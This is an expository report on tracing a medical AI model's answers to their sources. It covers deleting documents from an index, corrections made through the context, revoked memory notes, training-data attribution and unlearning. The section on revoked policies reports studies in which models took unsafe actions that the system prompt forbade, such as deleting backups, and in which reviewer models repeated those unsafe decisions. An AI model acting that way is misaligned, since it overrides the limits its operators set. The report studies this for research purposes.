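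None of these studies ran a removal, substitution or planting test on a closed frontier model. ContextCite and the best detectors need probabilities that such models don't expose. But the substitution and planting tests only require supplying edited passages and reading the new answer, so an operator could run them on its own system. Substitution may be harder to interpret on stronger models if their answers dispute planted values as often as Qwen2.5-14B's did.

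### What remains after deleting a document from the index

Once the hospital deletes guideline A, later searches stop returning it if the operator has removed every copy and every passage cut from it. In ProvenAI's source data, 464,067 of 973,367 passages were duplicates. That share is high because the benchmark supplies the same passages for many questions, but a hospital may also hold one guideline as a PDF, a web page and an email attachment. ProvenAI also keeps a copy of its records in a separate database for its dashboard, and deleting records from the search index alone would leave that copy in place.

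Deleting a passage from the index also changes which other passages the model receives. If the system sends the top five, the sixth-ranked passage moves up. A new answer to an old question may then differ because guideline A is gone or because the sixth passage was added. Removal tests don't replace the passage they remove, so they are a better check on an old answer than asking the question again on the cleaned index.

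Content from guideline A can remain in the system after the guideline is deleted. Many systems cache answers to common questions and return them without running the model, so a cached dose from guideline A can keep reaching doctors. The log entry for a reused answer may list no retrieved passages, unless the cache stores a link to the run that first wrote the answer. The index may also contain a summary of guideline A that the assistant wrote in May, which later logs will list under its own name. Deleting the guideline doesn't remove the summary, and finding it requires a record of its sources. If the logs hold only passage identifiers, the deletion also destroys the text needed for a removal test, so the hospital should move the guideline to an archive that the search engine can't reach.

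The model can also still answer from its own memory. When Abbas and colleagues asked their questions without any passages, the six models still produced the value for 10 to 60% of the claims that had followed the passages, and for 33 to 84% of those from memory. These were mostly facts from Wikipedia, which models see often in training, and a specialised dose limit may be less familiar to them. Telling a model to use only the supplied passages can reduce the risk. Khan and Bhuyan did this and told their models to reply "I don't know" otherwise. The models gave that reply to between 15 and 52% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining answers still came from memory.

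## What link remains when a model is corrected through its context?

After the hospital deletes guideline A, its assistant may still give the withdrawn dose from memory stored in the model's weights. The quickest remedy is to put a correction in the model's context. This correction can be a user's remark, a standing instruction or a stored note, and each leaves a different record.

Chat software normally sends the earlier turns back to the model with every new question, so a doctor's remark stays in the input for the rest of that conversation. A colleague who then opens a new conversation gets the uncorrected model. The software places the pharmacy's standing instruction before every user's question. It searches stored notes, such as "this ward limits the drug to 20 mg", much as it searches the guidelines.

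| Form | Which runs receive it | How long it lasts | What a log of it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's correction | Later turns of the same conversation | Until the conversation ends, or the software cuts or summarises the early turns | A user disputed one particular answer at a known time, rightly or wrongly |
| Standing instruction | Every run, for all users | Until the operator changes it | The exact text in force at a given time, if the operator keeps old versions |
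| Memory note | Later runs for which the search returns the note | Until a person or the system deletes, overwrites or expires it | The store held the note, whether or not the model received it |

Of the three, only the doctor's remark points to an earlier output. The safety officer can search for such remarks to list disputed answers, but the list will miss any wrong dose the doctor didn't notice. A standing instruction gives the right dose but doesn't identify the answers that gave the wrong one.

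A memory note may not contain the user's own words. According to *MEME* (2026), Mem0 uses an internal model to extract facts from the conversation and decide whether to add a contradicting fact to the store, replace the old fact with it or delete the old fact. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) objects that systems that overwrite old notes cannot distinguish a correction from the text it replaced. The paper promotes a rival product, but its objection applies to any store that keeps only its latest text. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that when notes are kept as plain text, the link between a fact and its source is lost.

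An operator can therefore log the exact text and time of a correction and still not know which earlier answers were wrong or whether a later answer followed the correction.

### Sorting answers by the time of the correction

Suppose the pharmacy noticed the wrong limit before the publisher withdrew guideline A. At 14:00 on day 60, the pharmacy added a standing instruction that the drug's daily limit is 20 mg, not 40 mg. Guideline A stayed in the index. Here are five answers about the drug.

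| Answer | Time of the run | Limit given | What the time settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 41 | 40 mg | The instruction had no influence |
| 2 | Day 52 | 20 mg | The instruction had no influence |
| 3 | Day 60, from 13:59 to 14:01 | 40 mg | Nothing, without a log of the input |
| 4 | Day 63 | 20 mg | The instruction may have had an influence |
| 5 | Day 71 | 40 mg | The instruction did not prevent the error |

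Answers 1 and 2 came before the instruction existed, so it can't have affected them. Their timing shows nothing else about them, and only the content of answer 2 shows that it was correct. The instruction's timestamp also records when the pharmacy acted, which may be long after the error began. Checking whether guideline A caused an answer requires the index log. If the log shows that the guideline was added on day 20, an answer of 40 mg from day 12 had some other cause.

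Answer 3 shows why the operator should store the instruction's version with each run. Its run finished after the instruction changed but may have started with the old text, and a change can also take time to reach every server.

Answer 4 may have followed the instruction, guideline B or the model's memory. The removal test can help show whether the instruction mattered. If the probability of "20 mg" is 0.95 with the instruction and 0.30 without it, the drop in log-probability is $\ln(0.95/0.30)$, about 1.15, and the instruction clearly mattered. If guideline B was also in the input, it could hide that effect, because either source could supply the dose. The hospital may not care which source produced a correct dose, but if the pharmacy later finds a mistake in the instruction, the hospital must find the answers that followed it.

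Answer 5 might have followed guideline A's passage or an old letter that the doctor pasted into the question. Some answers will be even harder to classify because they give one limit and mention the other, as models did when they reported a planted date while objecting to it. A safety officer who withdrew every answer from before 14:00 on day 60 and kept every later one would withdraw answer 2 needlessly and leave answer 5 in a patient's notes.

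### When a model takes back its own answer

Sometimes the correction comes from the model. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, define retraction as a model immediately acknowledging, without being asked to check, that its answer is wrong or doesn't fully meet the request. The model doesn't have to supply the right answer.

Their test required wrong answers that the model had the knowledge to recognise. They asked the model questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." If it answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born, and kept the case only if the reply contradicted the first answer. They then gave the model its original question and wrong answer, let it continue writing, and had a larger model judge whether it retracted the answer. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision is the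 share of its retractions that concerned wrong answers.

Recall on these questions was 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.13 for Olmo2-7B and 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a second set, which asked for the child of a named parent, no model exceeded 0.15. Precision on the first set was between 0.88 and 0.99, so the models seldom retracted but were usually right when they did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a recall of 0.53.

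To find out why recall was so low, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate right from wrong answers on unrelated quiz questions. They treat its score as the model's internal belief about an answer at that moment. On the test answers, the score was a better predictor of whether the model would retract an answer than of whether the answer was correct. A model could be able to state correctly where Clinton was born and still, just after naming her, be in the state the probe associates with a right answer.

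They then changed that state by adding or subtracting the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, a technique known as steering. Steering every answer towards "wrong" raised Llama 3.1 8B's recall to 0.93. But precision fell to 0.52 on a test set in which about half the answers were wrong, so the model was retracting right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. The rise in recall from 0.26 to 0.74 came from steering towards "wrong" only the answers that a second probe had judged incorrect. Precision was then 0.81, so about one retraction in five took back a correct answer. Yang and Jia report this result for one model on one set of questions.

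Steering works partly by keeping the model writing. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after the answer in 74% of cases. Adding only the word "is" after the name raised the model's recall on the first set to 0.57.

If the hospital's assistant behaved like these models, a search of its logs for retractions would return mostly real errors but miss most of the assistant's errors. The rates may not apply to reasoning models, which Yang and Jia excluded because they often take back statements as they work. The test also covers only errors that the model could recognise, and a model that learned guideline A's limit in training has no basis for identifying it as an error.

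Even a correct retraction changes nothing outside the conversation. Someone still has to read it, then find and correct any letter that repeats the dose.

### Notes that the system has revoked

A note in memory can carry either a correction or the error into later sessions. Many memory systems mark an outdated note as invalid but keep it. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a superseded note is still the right answer to a question about the past. The hospital needs that history to know what its assistant could have read in March. *PACMI* also passes the change on to notes that depend on the outdated one. But marking a note as invalid is useful only if it keeps the note out of later answers.

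Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this in five systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, such as an old rule that personal data may go to outside vendors and a new one forbidding it. Then they asked each system an ordinary question and passed the notes it returned to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

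None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. When the change arrived as plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee kept both policies and recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. *MemShift* had similarly found that Mem0 logged no updates or deletions after its sources changed. Zep recorded the revocation in six scenarios but didn't expose the note's status, so the application couldn't filter by it. Graphiti recorded it in four and exposed the status, but its default search still returned revoked notes.

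When Shen and colleagues stored mem0's old policy with an expiry mark, mem0's default search left it out. With that filter off, mem0, like Graphiti, returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. The models took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 60.0% between models and didn't follow their general capability. The models received only the text of the notes, without dates or status, so they had little indication of which policy was current. Filtering out revoked notes before the model read them cut the rate to zero, while telling the model to disregard superseded facts cut it only to 37.2%.

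Models sometimes acted on a revoked note even when the system prompt explicitly forbade the unsafe action. In the five scenarios with such a rule, they took the action in 12.9% of trials, and one scenario, about deleting backups, accounted for 83 of those 116 failures. The rate was 81.0% in the four scenarios without a rule, but these described different situations, so the gap doesn't measure how much the rule helped.

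To trace outputs, the operator needs a record of the notes that each run received, because a log entry that the system revoked a note on day 60 does not prove that later answers were free of it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that creates such a record for AI agents that rejoin a shared project after an absence. The software checks which of an agent's old notes still apply, then issues a signed list of the notes the agent may use, with a digital fingerprint of each. Rejected notes can stay in an audit store that the agent doesn't read.

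Filtering out revoked notes also fails once the model has written its own conclusion into memory. Shen and colleagues took runs on Graphiti in which a model had chosen the unsafe action, stored that decision as a new note, and gave related tasks to further models. The filter let the new note through because it carried no revocation mark. When the researchers wrote the decisions directly into the store, the next model took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs with the filter on, and the third did so in 83.1%. When they used Graphiti's normal intake, which kept only 22 of 358 decisions as current notes, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. In the hospital, deleting a note about guideline A would likewise leave a later note that reads "patient's limit is 40 mg".

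A second opinion from the same memory isn't an independent check either. In a related test without the filter, one model made the decision, and a reviewer model had to identify which action the policy required without seeing the first model's task or proposal. When the first model had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of runs, or 81.7% when the first model left no note of its decision. If the safety officer asks the assistant to recheck its old answers, the assistant may find the same notes and repeat the same dose.

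### Changes that nobody states outright

Shen and colleagues told each system that the policy had changed, but in ordinary conversation people often leave others to infer a change. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such cases and hid them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes, although nobody has told it that the user no longer cycles.

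Each case has three questions: one about whether the old fact still holds, one that assumes it does, and an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. When both statements concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact. A doctor who asks "Since the limit is 40 mg, how should I divide the dose?" is also assuming the old fact.

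Memory products helped little. Five of them, all running on GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1% and 17.8%, while the model alone scored 8.7%. In LightMem, the best of the five, the search returned the new statement for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. Most of the trouble seems to start when the system stores the new statement. At that step, LightMem found the outdated note in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. A prototype by Chao and colleagues scored 68.0%. When it stores new evidence, it checks which older notes still hold.

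*STALE* excludes explicit corrections, so its scores don't show how often a model ignores a plain "that dose is wrong". Xiong and colleagues found that their checks didn't consistently improve results on a benchmark with explicit replacements, but improved them a lot on the harder *STALE* cases. They conclude that ordinary storage can handle an explicit change if it preserves the link between the old and new notes. Shen and colleagues' results show how often systems fail to record that link from plain text. An operator who finds an error in memory should therefore mark the faulty note directly rather than rely on the system to infer the change from a conversation.

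### Corrections lost in summaries

A correction can also disappear from the model's input during a long conversation. A model can take only a limited amount of text at once, so software eventually drops the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary written by a model. Suppose the summary includes the doctor's question about a kidney dose but leaves out her objection to the answer. Later runs no longer receive the correction, although the full conversation log still contains it. Someone who read only that log would wrongly assume that the model had the correction in its input for every later answer.

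The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) cites an experiment, *Supersede*, that measured how much accuracy on updated facts fell when a model kept its own limited notes instead of the full text. Xiong and colleagues cite another test, in which a model got 56.85% of the questions it had first answered correctly wrong after a misleading group discussion and a rewrite of its memory. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the rewrite from that of the discussion. The failures in *STALE* had a different cause, at least for models that read the history directly. When a history was too long for a model, Chao and colleagues cut only unrelated conversations, so both the old and the new statement remained.

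Chu's own experiment, which used intensive-care records and two 7-billion-parameter models, is closer to the hospital's problem. Chu changed the strength of one drug in a medication order, then asked the models for a current medication list. Models that reread the records gave the new strength for all 13 patients. Models that worked from extracted facts and summaries gave it for eight or nine, even though the system had rebuilt or repaired those notes after the change. In every miss, the new strength was in the model's input but the model left it out, and in most of them it had already omitted that drug before the change. A larger confirmatory study found no statistically significant advantage for rereading.

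In a separate test, Chu added a record from a source that the models were allowed to read but not to use for the medication list. In ten runs on short records, a model working from memory listed the drug from that record anyway. Each time, the stored notes showed how the drug had reached the model's input. In 38 other runs, the drug reached the input by the same route, but the model did not list it.

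## Can an answer given from a model's weights be traced to training data?

The hospital's assistant gave a limit of 40 mg on day 12, before guideline A was in the index. If the figure wasn't in the input, the model probably produced it from its weights and may have learned it from a copy of the guideline. The hospital can't check this in its own logs, because the model would have learned the figure earlier, during the developer's training run.

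### Why training leaves no record of the link

Training software shows the model a small batch of documents at a time. For each batch it computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the model's error would rise if that weight rose. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version, with $\eta$ for the step size and $B_t$ for the batch at step $t$, the final weights are

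$$\theta_T=\theta_0-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla L(B_t,\theta_{t-1}).$$

The weights hold only the combined result of all the training updates. Each update also depends on the earlier ones, so guideline A would have had a somewhat different effect at another point in the run. A developer can log which documents were in each batch. That log would show that the model was trained on guideline A before day 12, but not that the answer depended on it.

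The direct way to test whether an answer came from a guideline is to retrain the model without that guideline. To find an answer's source this way, the developer would have to retrain once for every training sample, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls infeasible. Practical methods estimate a sample's effect after training, and most need the checkpoint that gave the answer and the data used to train it. A newer checkpoint is a different model and may have learned the dose from other documents.

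### Influence functions

The best-known estimate comes from statistics of the 1970s, and researchers brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The score of a training document $z$ for a given answer is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

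Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer given its question, and $\theta$ is the model's final weights. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the direction of weight changes that would make the answer more likely. $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's error on document $z$, so training on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla L$. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. It measures how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from their final values, and its inverse shrinks changes in directions where the error rises sharply. With $N$ documents in the training set, removing $z$ should change the answer's log-probability by about $-I(z)/N$.

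Suppose a model has two weights, and raising either one makes "40 mg" more likely at the same rate, so $\nabla f=(1,1)$. Training on guideline A raises both weights equally, so $-\nabla L=(1,1)$. If the training loss has curvature 1 in each weight, the score is $1+1=2$. If the curvature in the second weight is 10 instead, the score falls to $1+0.1=1.1$.

The formula assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the error. Developers stop training large models before that point, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case $H$ has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix with a small constant added to its diagonal. The score then estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to one document while keeping its weights and predictions close to their present values, which may differ from the effect of training from scratch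 without the document.

The matrix would also have a row and a column for every weight. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of the matrix with much smaller matrices. Engineers fit it once per model. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the weights. They checked the scores against answers to the adjusted-model question instead of retraining the model.

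Computing gradients for the training documents takes the most compute. Searching the whole corpus costs as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a naive search repeats this for every answer. To reduce the computation, they searched only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the answer, though this misses documents with different wording. They also compressed the gradients of hundreds of answers so that they could search for all of them in one pass over the documents.

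Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compressed the documents' gradients instead. Their method, TrackStar, reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers and saves the result. The saved gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model and its 365 million training passages took up 87 terabytes and could be reused for later queries. A developer who wants this option has to keep the checkpoint and either the training data or the saved gradients, and the hospital has to keep each answer with its complete input.

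### What the influential documents say

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard word-matching search, on 5,415 factual questions. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the questions, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on each top-ranked passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. Many of TrackStar's passages only hinted at the answer. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a reasonable guess.

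Wrong answers were harder to trace to a statement. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and TrackStar found a passage stating the wrong answer for 28.5% of these. Many of the answers with such a passage weren't really errors. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed only "comedian". When TrackStar found no such passage, the model often seems to have guessed from partial information. Some wrong doses in the hospital's records may likewise not come from a faulty document, and a search that starts from guideline A would miss them.

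Tracing can also miss a source because of its word order. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text showed significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A guideline that reads "40 mg is the daily limit for this drug" might therefore have an influence score near zero for a question that names the drug and asks for its limit.

### Checking influence scores by retraining

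Chang and colleagues considered retraining impractical for a model of their size, so tests that use retraining involve smaller models or less training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model once on all the data and once without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, or only the rarer half. For facts that only the full model had learned, they checked whether influence scores pointed to sentences with both halves.

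Sentences that stated the fact made up at most 35% of the top ten for the model trained on openly licensed text and 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia. With one common method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact. Removing the sentences that stated the facts had little effect on accuracy, which fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on the open text and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia for facts that the data covered. The filter may have missed some wordings, and there was only one training run per setting, but the models evidently learned many of these facts without the sentences that stated them most directly.

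The ranking gets worse when more documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. In their simpler task, when they raised the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the true sources that EK-FAC ranked at the top fell from 0.70 to 0.45. For TRAK, another gradient method, it fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. A dose limit that appears in dozens of guidelines, textbooks and web pages is closer to the 50-document case.

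Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the usual gradient, which multiplies each token's contribution by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned guideline A so well that it predicts "40" with probability 0.99, this factor is 0.01, and the token that matters most adds almost nothing to the score. Averaging over a long document shrinks its contribution further. When they removed the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of true sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

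They also tested the changes by retraining on an existing set of facts from Wikipedia. They removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model eight times with different random seeds, and measured the average drop in accuracy. When they removed the most documents, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, and using the new gradient alone increased it from 8% to 40% for TRAK. This is fairly good evidence that the scores can pick out a group of documents that affects accuracy, but it doesn't show that any one document in the group caused a particular answer.

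Another retraining test is closer to the hospital's problem. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for example by changing Italy to Canada. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and retraining made the model repeat the false facts less often. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of filtering the data. Sindlinger and colleagues note that methods which follow the training run step by step, such as *MAGIC* (2025), may match real retraining more closely but scale poorly to many queries.

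### Matching an answer's words to the training text

A simpler approach is to look for training documents that contain the answer's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models. It indexes their full training data, which for the 32-billion-parameter model is about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, so one lookup finds the longest match for any part of the answer. The software keeps the matches made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each.

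A search takes 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. The developer has to keep the training text and its index. The search doesn't use the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the answer.

A match between a model's answer and its training data can't prove that the data caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem and wrote out the calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line appears word for word in its training data. The model may have memorised the line, but it could also have learned the method from other examples and written the same line.

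The true source may also be missing from the results. If the sentence with the dose limit appears in 200 training documents, OLMoTrace lists ten of them at random, so guideline A has a 5% chance of being included. Paraphrase also breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. In passages longer than 15 tokens, each new name interrupted the match, and the true source no longer ranked first.

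Liu and colleagues tested whether the documents were relevant to the answer, but did not retrain the model without them. In an early version, an expert rated the top document 1.90 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those ratings are useful to a reader who wants background on a claim, but they don't measure how much the documents influenced the answer.

### Training a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, build the link in during training. They give each dataset a source tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary, and train the model on every question and answer in two forms. One form is ordinary. In the other, a debug marker comes before the question and the dataset's tag follows the answer. The training error is the weighted sum

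$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer and tag}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the tagged form counts. In normal use the model only answers. When a developer adds the debug marker, it also gives the tag of the dataset it associates with the answer. This costs one ordinary run of the model, and the developer has to keep the tagged model and a list of what each dataset contained.

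Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, one of them medical. On held-out questions, the models named the right dataset 95.89% and 95.68% of the time on average. But a separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, which had no part in writing the answers, scored 97.95% and 98.57%. A model can therefore score highly just by recognising which dataset a question and answer resemble.

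Other tests suggest that the tags don't depend only on wording. When the models could answer only with a letter, methods that matched the answer's text failed, but DebugLM still usually named the right dataset, although the models could still read the question. Mo and colleagues checked the tags against the dataset labels but did not retrain without a dataset to see whether the answers tagged with it would change. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure whether an answer depended on the dataset named in its tag.

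Developers can also use the tags to suppress a source. If a developer puts the debug marker and a dataset's tag before a question, the model refuses to answer when the question falls within that dataset and answers normally otherwise. In the tests, it refused nearly all the targeted questions and almost none of the others. This requires no retraining because the model learned in advance to refuse this way, but what it learned from the data stays in the weights. If guideline A shared a tag with all public medical text, the hospital's only way to stop the wrong dose within minutes would be to make its assistant refuse most medical questions.

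Mo and colleagues tested finer tags, giving a separate one to each of 199 invented authors within one dataset, and the models still identified them well. As they acknowledge, it is not yet known whether this would work with millions of overlapping sources. The tags also can't be added to a model that already exists.

### From one bad document to 10,000 answers

These methods mostly trace backward, from an answer to training data. Tracing forward from guideline A requires scoring each of the safety officer's 10,000 stored answers. The table gives rough estimates of cost and time. It assumes that a pass over the training corpus costs $1 million, the low end of Grosse and colleagues' estimate, and that running the model or computing a gradient for one answer takes one second. The time for OLMoTrace was measured.

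| Method | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of every training document, one answer per pass | $1 million | $10 billion |
| The same, with 200 answers sharing each pass | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Influence of guideline A alone | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| OLMoTrace | 4.46 seconds | 12.4 hours |
| DebugLM source tag | 1 second | 2.8 hours |

The calculation in the third row takes little compute because the document is already known. Once the developer has fitted the approximation to $H$, the software computes $H^{-1}\nabla L$ for guideline A once and combines it with one gradient per answer, without processing the other training documents. With saved gradients like TrackStar's, the full backward search also becomes manageable after the first pass. The compressed gradients of all 10,000 answers would fill about 2.6 gigabytes, so the software could compare them all with the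 collection while reading it once.

Interpreting the scores is harder than computing them. The retraining tests ranked documents for one answer at a time, which doesn't show that scores for different answers are comparable. The safety officer would have 10,000 scores and no tested cut-off above which to withdraw an answer. A developer could set one by planting an invented guideline in the training data, as Yu and colleagues did with invented facts, and counting how many of the answers that used it score above each possible cut-off. Copies of guideline A remain a problem, because adding up their scores fails here as it does for duplicate passages in the input.

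Retraining is more practical for finding which answers depend on a known guideline than for finding which document an answer came from. The developer can train a single new model without guideline A and its copies, then compare the probability of each of the 10,000 stored answers under the old and new weights. But two training runs on identical data can give different probabilities, so the developer would need several runs with the guideline and several without. Each run would cost $1 million or more, which might be justified for a dangerous error in a widely used model, but hardly for one dose limit.

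DebugLM would make the search a lookup if the hospital had stored a tag with every answer. For older answers, the developer could give the tagged model the stored question and answer and read the probability of each tag. But if one tag covers all public medical text, most of the 10,000 answers will carry it. OLMoTrace is even less suitable because it may drop guideline A from its results. A text search of the stored answers for the guideline's figures takes only seconds.

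If the hospital rents a closed model, it can run only that last search by itself, because the developer holds the weights and the training data.

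## What happens to the links when a model is retrained, edited or made to unlearn?

If the developer of the hospital's model confirms that guideline A was in the training data and decides to correct the weights, it can retrain from the start, train the existing model further, edit a single fact, or use one of two kinds of unlearning. These methods differ in how well the developer can prove that the guideline's effect is gone, and none of them produces a list of the stored answers that depended on the guideline.

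### Five ways to correct the weights

*AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to remove the effects of improperly used training data. Its standard is that the corrected model should behave like one that never saw the data, which doesn't require it to answer badly about that data. A model made to forget one photograph of a dog should still recognise a dog. Likewise, if ten textbooks repeat guideline A's limit, a model that had never seen the guideline might still answer "40 mg".

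Retraining from the start meets this standard because the new weights come only from data without guideline A. Achille and colleagues call this guarantee deterministic. The guarantee holds only if the developer finds every copy of the guideline, including any text in the training data that an earlier model generated from it. If the developer saved checkpoints during the original run, it can restart from the last one before the guideline appeared, which saves a lot of computation when the guideline came late.

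Further fine-tuning starts from the old weights and trains the model on extra examples that give the right limit. This adds new updates to the earlier ones without removing the update from guideline A. Tests can show that the model now answers "20 mg", but not that it has lost what it learned from guideline A.

Knowledge editing changes fewer weights. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* notes that researchers can sometimes locate a specific fact within a model's network. An edit alters the weights there so that the model gives a different answer. Researchers again test whether this worked by asking the model questions. An edit that corrects the answer to "What is the daily limit?" may not correct a dose calculation that uses the limit.

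Approximate unlearning estimates what the weights would have been without the data and adjusts them to match. Many methods use influence functions for the estimate. Because these estimates are unreliable for large networks, some methods also add random noise to the weights to hide any remaining information about the data. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the remaining information is below a certain amount. Researchers can calculate that amount for simple models but have to measure it for large ones. Adding more noise hides more of the data but makes the model less accurate.

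Exact unlearning requires preparation before training. In SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate submodel on each, and combines their answers. If guideline A is only in shard 4, the developer can delete submodel 4 or retrain it without the guideline. The other submodels were never trained on it, so the guarantee is as strong as for full retraining and takes much less computation. But every question has to go through all the submodels, and each is trained on less data, which can reduce accuracy.

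| Method | What changes | Evidence that the guideline's effect is gone | What a comparison with the old model can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start | All the weights | The new training data, if no copy remains | Whether an answer's probability shifted, given several training runs of each kind |
| Further fine-tuning | The old weights, adjusted | Tests of new answers | The effect of the extra examples |
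| Knowledge editing | A small part of the weights | Tests of new answers | Which answers the edit reaches |
| Approximate unlearning | The old weights, shifted and often noisier | A statistical bound or measurements | An estimate of which answers depended on the guideline |
| SISA | One submodel | The data in the remaining shards | Which answers depended on the whole shard |

### Does the model drop a withdrawn claim?

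*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tests approximate unlearning on claims that include 141 from 91 retracted papers. For each claim, a language model wrote questions in four formats, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, and the researchers split the questions into two sets. They trained a model to stop answering one set correctly, then tested it on both. A model that had unlearned the claim itself should do worse on both sets.

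The table gives some of the results for the retracted papers. Gradient difference trains a model to do worse on the chosen questions while keeping its performance on others. Negative preference optimisation trains the model to avoid the old answers, and here it is also combined with training to preserve other knowledge.

| Model and method | Set used for unlearning | Accuracy on that set | Accuracy on the other set | General knowledge test |
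|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | First | 88% → 45% | 85% → 78% | 59% → 59% |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | Second | 85% → 44% | 88% → 55% | 59% → 56% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | First | 85% → 68% | 76% → 75% | 65% → 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, negative preference optimisation | Second | 76% → 2% | 85% → 44% | 65% → 56% |

The researchers conclude that forgetting is mostly limited to the questions used in training. That fits both results from the first set, but not those from the second, where accuracy on questions outside the training also fell, by 33 points for OLMo and 40 for Llama. Llama also lost general knowledge, so the training may have damaged the model broadly.

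A score of 2% is also suspiciously low. Most of the question formats offer a fixed choice of answers, so a model that had never seen the papers would probably score higher by guessing. By Achille and colleagues' standard, a model that scores 2% has learned to avoid the answers rather than forgotten the papers. They warn that forcing a change like this can make the affected data more visible and open to attack.

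The evidence so far suggests that newer training text, which includes retraction notices and news about them, may not be enough to correct a model without a special method. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise questionable studies 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and it gave 190 of the studies relatively high scores. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* also describes a May 2025 study in the *Journal of Advanced Research*, which found that chatbots use material from retracted papers in their answers.

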